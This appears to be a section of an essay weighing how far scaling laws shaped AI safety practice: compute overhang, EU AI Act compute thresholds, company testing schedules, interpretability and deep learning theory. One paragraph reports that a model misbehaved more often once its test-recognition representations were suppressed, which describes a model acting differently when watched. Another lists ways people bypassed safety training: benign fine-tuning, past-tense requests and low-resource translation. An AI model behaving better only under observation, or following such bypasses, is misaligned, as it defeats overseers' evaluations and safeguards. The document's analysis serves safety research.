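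Falling chip prices alone would not have created much of an overhang by 2021. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, waiting a year would have made GPT-3 about 28 percent cheaper to train. A better argument for gradual scaling is that a late starter could still have caused a large jump by suddenly spending much more. But GPT-3 was itself a large jump, at ten times the size of the largest earlier dense model, so people who wanted gradual progress had reason to object to it.

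Anthropic's defence depends more on influence. Amodei told Patel that researchers learn which safety methods work mainly by trying them on the strongest models, and he doubted that work on weaker ones would teach them enough. He also hoped for what he calls a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's safety research to attract staff. His example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He said Anthropic had used this work in recruiting until other companies took it up too. This is his own account, and a company can copy a rival's safety research while also racing to match its models.

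He conceded that staying at the frontier has large costs as well as benefits. In 2023 he said one solution was for companies or governments to choose to scale more slowly than they could, which Anthropic would support. The company's pause on releasing new advanced models in November 2026 was a partial example, since it limited releases but not necessarily training. Critics can reply that such pauses are needed sooner because the same people helped speed up AI development.

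The remaining defence is that scaling laws gave the world more warning. That is true only if they sped up recognition of the danger by more than they sped up the danger itself. If people recognised the danger three years earlier and dangerous models arrived one year earlier, society gained two years to prepare. If both came a year earlier, society gained no extra time, and safety research had a year less to mature.

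Developers and investors seem to have received the warning first. Amodei wrote an early memo on what he called the "big blob of compute", and told Patel that he had shown it to only a few people. He was partly inspired by Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept his early work on nuclear chain reactions secret. By 2020 his team was publishing its scaling laws, which let safety researchers use them but also gave competitors a reason to build larger models. Most governments took their warning from ChatGPT, which showed the public what frontier models could do. They began to act on frontier AI only in 2023, when the competition was already under way.

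## How far scaling laws changed safety practice, compared with other research

When companies and governments began to write rules for frontier AI in 2023, they tied several of them to training compute. Scaling laws are therefore an obvious candidate for the clearest case of deep learning science changing safety practice. Deep learning science here means research into how networks learn and why they behave as they do. It excludes techniques such as RLHF, which developers adopted because they worked. A finding deserves full credit for a safety practice if it meets four criteria:

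1. Official documents, such as laws and company policies, rely on the finding.
2. Somebody made a different decision because of it.
3. The inference from the finding to the practice was sound.
4. The practice would probably not exist without it.

Scaling laws clearly meet the first criterion but only partly meet the others. Legislators may have chosen compute for legal thresholds mainly because it is easy to count, rather than because of scaling laws.

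### What the documents rely on

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on scaling laws most directly. It cited the paper by Kaplan's team and scheduled its tests by effective compute, which depends on a fitted curve.

The EU's AI Act assumes that capability rises with training compute, but not that it follows a power law. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls cumulative training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Specialists often use the term "scaling law" for this looser relationship. Pistillo and Villalobos call scaling laws the "bedrock" of compute thresholds, and in the same sentence describe them as the observation that a model's training compute correlates with its performance.

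Outside experts who advised the European Commission wanted to use scaling laws more widely. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists the link between compute and capability first among the advantages of a compute threshold. It also proposes using that link for enforcement, by investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Another study in the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying high-impact capabilities with observational scaling laws, the approach that Ruan's team used to predict agents' performance. Under this proposal, scores on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and HumanEval would be combined into one measure, and the threshold would be based on an existing model. Neither study represents the Commission's position.

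Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary in how much they use scaling laws. Barnett and Besiroglu used Chinchilla's formula directly in their calculation, and Cotra used a power law to estimate how much data a larger network needs. METR's time-horizon trend uses neither. All three are research publications, so they change a decision only if a funder, company or government acts on them.

### Decisions and the inferences behind them

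OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expressed their testing intervals as multiples of effective compute, which they could hardly have done without scaling laws. The EU used training compute to decide which companies must notify the Commission and assess systemic risks. Neither the companies' intervals nor the EU's threshold was derived from a scaling law. The EU and California also rejected Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pretraining compute, the most specific advice anyone drew from scaling laws.

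Scaling laws gave weaker support to safety practices that used the fitted formula more directly. The EU's compute threshold, as a first filter, needs only a correlation between compute and capability, and that correlation was strong when the EU chose the threshold. Anthropic's testing schedule needed a limit on how quickly a dangerous ability could develop as compute grew. A loss curve doesn't provide one, and Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it couldn't predict how large the buffer should be. The Direct Approach used the formula most literally, and its result depends heavily on a guess about how perceptive human judges are.

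### Whether compute was simply easy to count

Heim and Koessler give six reasons for using training compute in regulation. Only two of them depend on a link between compute and capability:

| Reason for using training compute | Depends on a link to capability |
|---|---|
| It indicates a model's capabilities and risks | Yes |
| It is hard to evade, because using less usually makes a model weaker | Yes |
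| It is simple and cheap to calculate | No |
| Developers can estimate it before training | No |
| Outsiders, such as cloud providers, can verify it | No |
| It rises with cost, so the rules fall on the best-funded developers | No |

Official explanations for compute thresholds often give practical reasons. The European Commission said it used compute for its lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for general-purpose models because compute combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It called compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and said it would keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply. *Recital 112* of the AI Act justifies early notification by the fact that developers plan and allocate compute in advance, rather than by what models can do.

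Other rules and proposals also suggest that regulators wanted measurable criteria. Biden's executive order separately required reporting of computing clusters above a certain speed. Heim and Koessler note that this requirement covered possession of the hardware, even if the owner used it to run models instead of training them. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a draft Chinese AI law, written by scholars, that would identify important models by their compute, parameters or scale of use.

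If regulators had chosen compute mainly because of scaling laws, a weaker link between compute and capability should have led them to look for a replacement. If they had chosen it mainly because they could count it, they would have kept it until they found something else as easy to count. By 2025, Erben and colleagues thought that the correlation between pretraining compute and capabilities had weakened, partly because models were reasoning for longer and learning from synthetic data. They still recommended a compute threshold, raised to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because other measures did worse on the practical requirements. They thought it worked best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

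The Commission has kept its threshold too, while all three companies have dropped their compute intervals. This pattern favours the practical explanation for why compute remains in the law, since a company can test its own models at any time but a regulator has to decide which models to examine before it has access to any of them. It doesn't explain why legislators first worried about large training runs. They needed some reason to expect larger runs to produce more capable models.

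Some compute threshold would probably exist even if nobody had fitted a scaling curve, because by 2023 anyone who compared GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 could see that larger training runs had produced better models. But scaling laws also encouraged investment, as Ganguli and colleagues observed, so without them there might have been fewer large models to regulate in 2023.

The other two practices would also have existed in some form. The three companies still test for dangerous abilities, so only the interval between tests came from scaling laws. Forecasters were comparing computers with brains long before anyone fitted a scaling law to a language model. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was using the falling price of computation to predict human-level machines. Scaling laws let later forecasters estimate the cost of training a model as well as the cost of running one.

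### Other research by the same criteria

Among other research areas, interpretability has the strongest claim to have changed safety practice. Anthropic used it in the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, and in some scenarios the model then misbehaved more often. It is unclear whether any decision depended on this result, and Anthropic released the model. But drawing a safety conclusion from the result took only a short inference, and nobody could have run this check without interpretability research. On the third and fourth criteria, interpretability is arguably a clearer case of research changing practice than scaling laws, though it has affected far fewer rules.

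The methods behind such checks are still immature. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most studies of a network's internal circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in training. Their findings may therefore not apply to other models. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding interpretable features, can also produce different features from the same model when researchers train them from different random starting points.

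Research on shortcut learning has shown that networks often reach the right answer using cues that happen to work on a particular test. Underspecification is the related problem that models with equally good test scores can behave differently elsewhere. Biderman and colleagues cite models that used simple grammatical patterns to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and that failed on questions designed so that those patterns gave the wrong answer. This is a sound warning for evaluators who use a benchmark as a stand-in for a dangerous capability. But engineers were testing systems under unfamiliar conditions long before this research, so it mainly improved an existing practice.

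Infinite-width theory studies how a network behaves as its layers widen without limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's main practical result, a rule for how settings such as the learning rate should change with width. Developers can use the rule to tune a small model and apply the same basic settings to a large one. This could indirectly help safety forecasts, because Porian's team found that poorly tuned small models can give a scaling law the wrong slope.

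Researchers in singular learning theory try to explain training as a sequence of abrupt changes that depend on the geometry of the loss, or how the loss varies with the parameters. If they succeed, the theory could help predict emergent abilities. According to Simon and colleagues, these researchers are still looking for a predictive theory, so it is too early to expect a safety rule based on it.

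### Measurement and theory

Even where scaling laws deserve credit, the credit may belong more to measurement than to theory. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits before anyone could explain them. They write that researchers still don't know why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. No existing theory reliably predicts the exponent from the data and network design across realistic settings. Earlier theory had suggested exponents well above most of those Hestness and colleagues measured. Companies and legislators were therefore relying on a measured trend.

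This objection is right about the history, but a measured trend can still justify a rule. Sailors used tide tables before they had a theory of gravity. A theory becomes useful when somebody needs to know where a trend will stop or to predict something nobody has measured.

Biderman and colleagues illustrate the second use with a prediction by Charles Darwin. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube almost 30 centimetres long, and predicted that it was pollinated by a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin predicted an animal that nobody had recorded, whereas a scaling law extends existing measurements. Safety planners who worry about abilities that no current model has would like to make predictions like Darwin's.

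Biderman and colleagues want a science of deep learning that lets researchers predict what a training run will produce, intervene when a run is going wrong, and design training so that it reliably produces the desired properties. Each of these is harder than the one before, and scaling laws have achieved the first for loss. Biderman and colleagues treat these abilities as signs of progress towards a theory that explains why training produces the behaviour it does. They argue against opaque successes, which include predictions that explain nothing.

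Attempts to predict other properties have had less success. Researchers tried to forecast which passages a large model would memorise, which matters for privacy. Checkpoints from partway through the same training run gave better forecasts than fully trained smaller models, but neither method was accurate enough, and the problem remains open. The result suggests that some properties depend on how a particular run unfolds, in which case a series of small models would miss information that safety planners need.

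The best argument for treating this research as safety work is that developers often train a model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, and those corrections are fragile. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which people got around them by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, putting a request in the past tense or translating it into a language with little training data. If researchers understood why a behaviour develops, developers might be able to prevent it during training. Simon and colleagues add that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

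Sceptics can reply that developers are releasing models now and need safeguards before a theory is ready. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, and Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. The history of scaling laws partly supports the sceptics, because measurements influenced company policies and laws while their explanation was still in dispute. It also shows the limits of measuring the wrong quantity, since Anthropic had good data on how loss changes with scale but needed to know how quickly dangerous abilities change to set its buffer. It could in principle have learned this from a theory or from a long series of tests on the dangerous tasks themselves. The tests are closer to being available, since METR has already built such a series for software tasks without a theory of why its trend holds.
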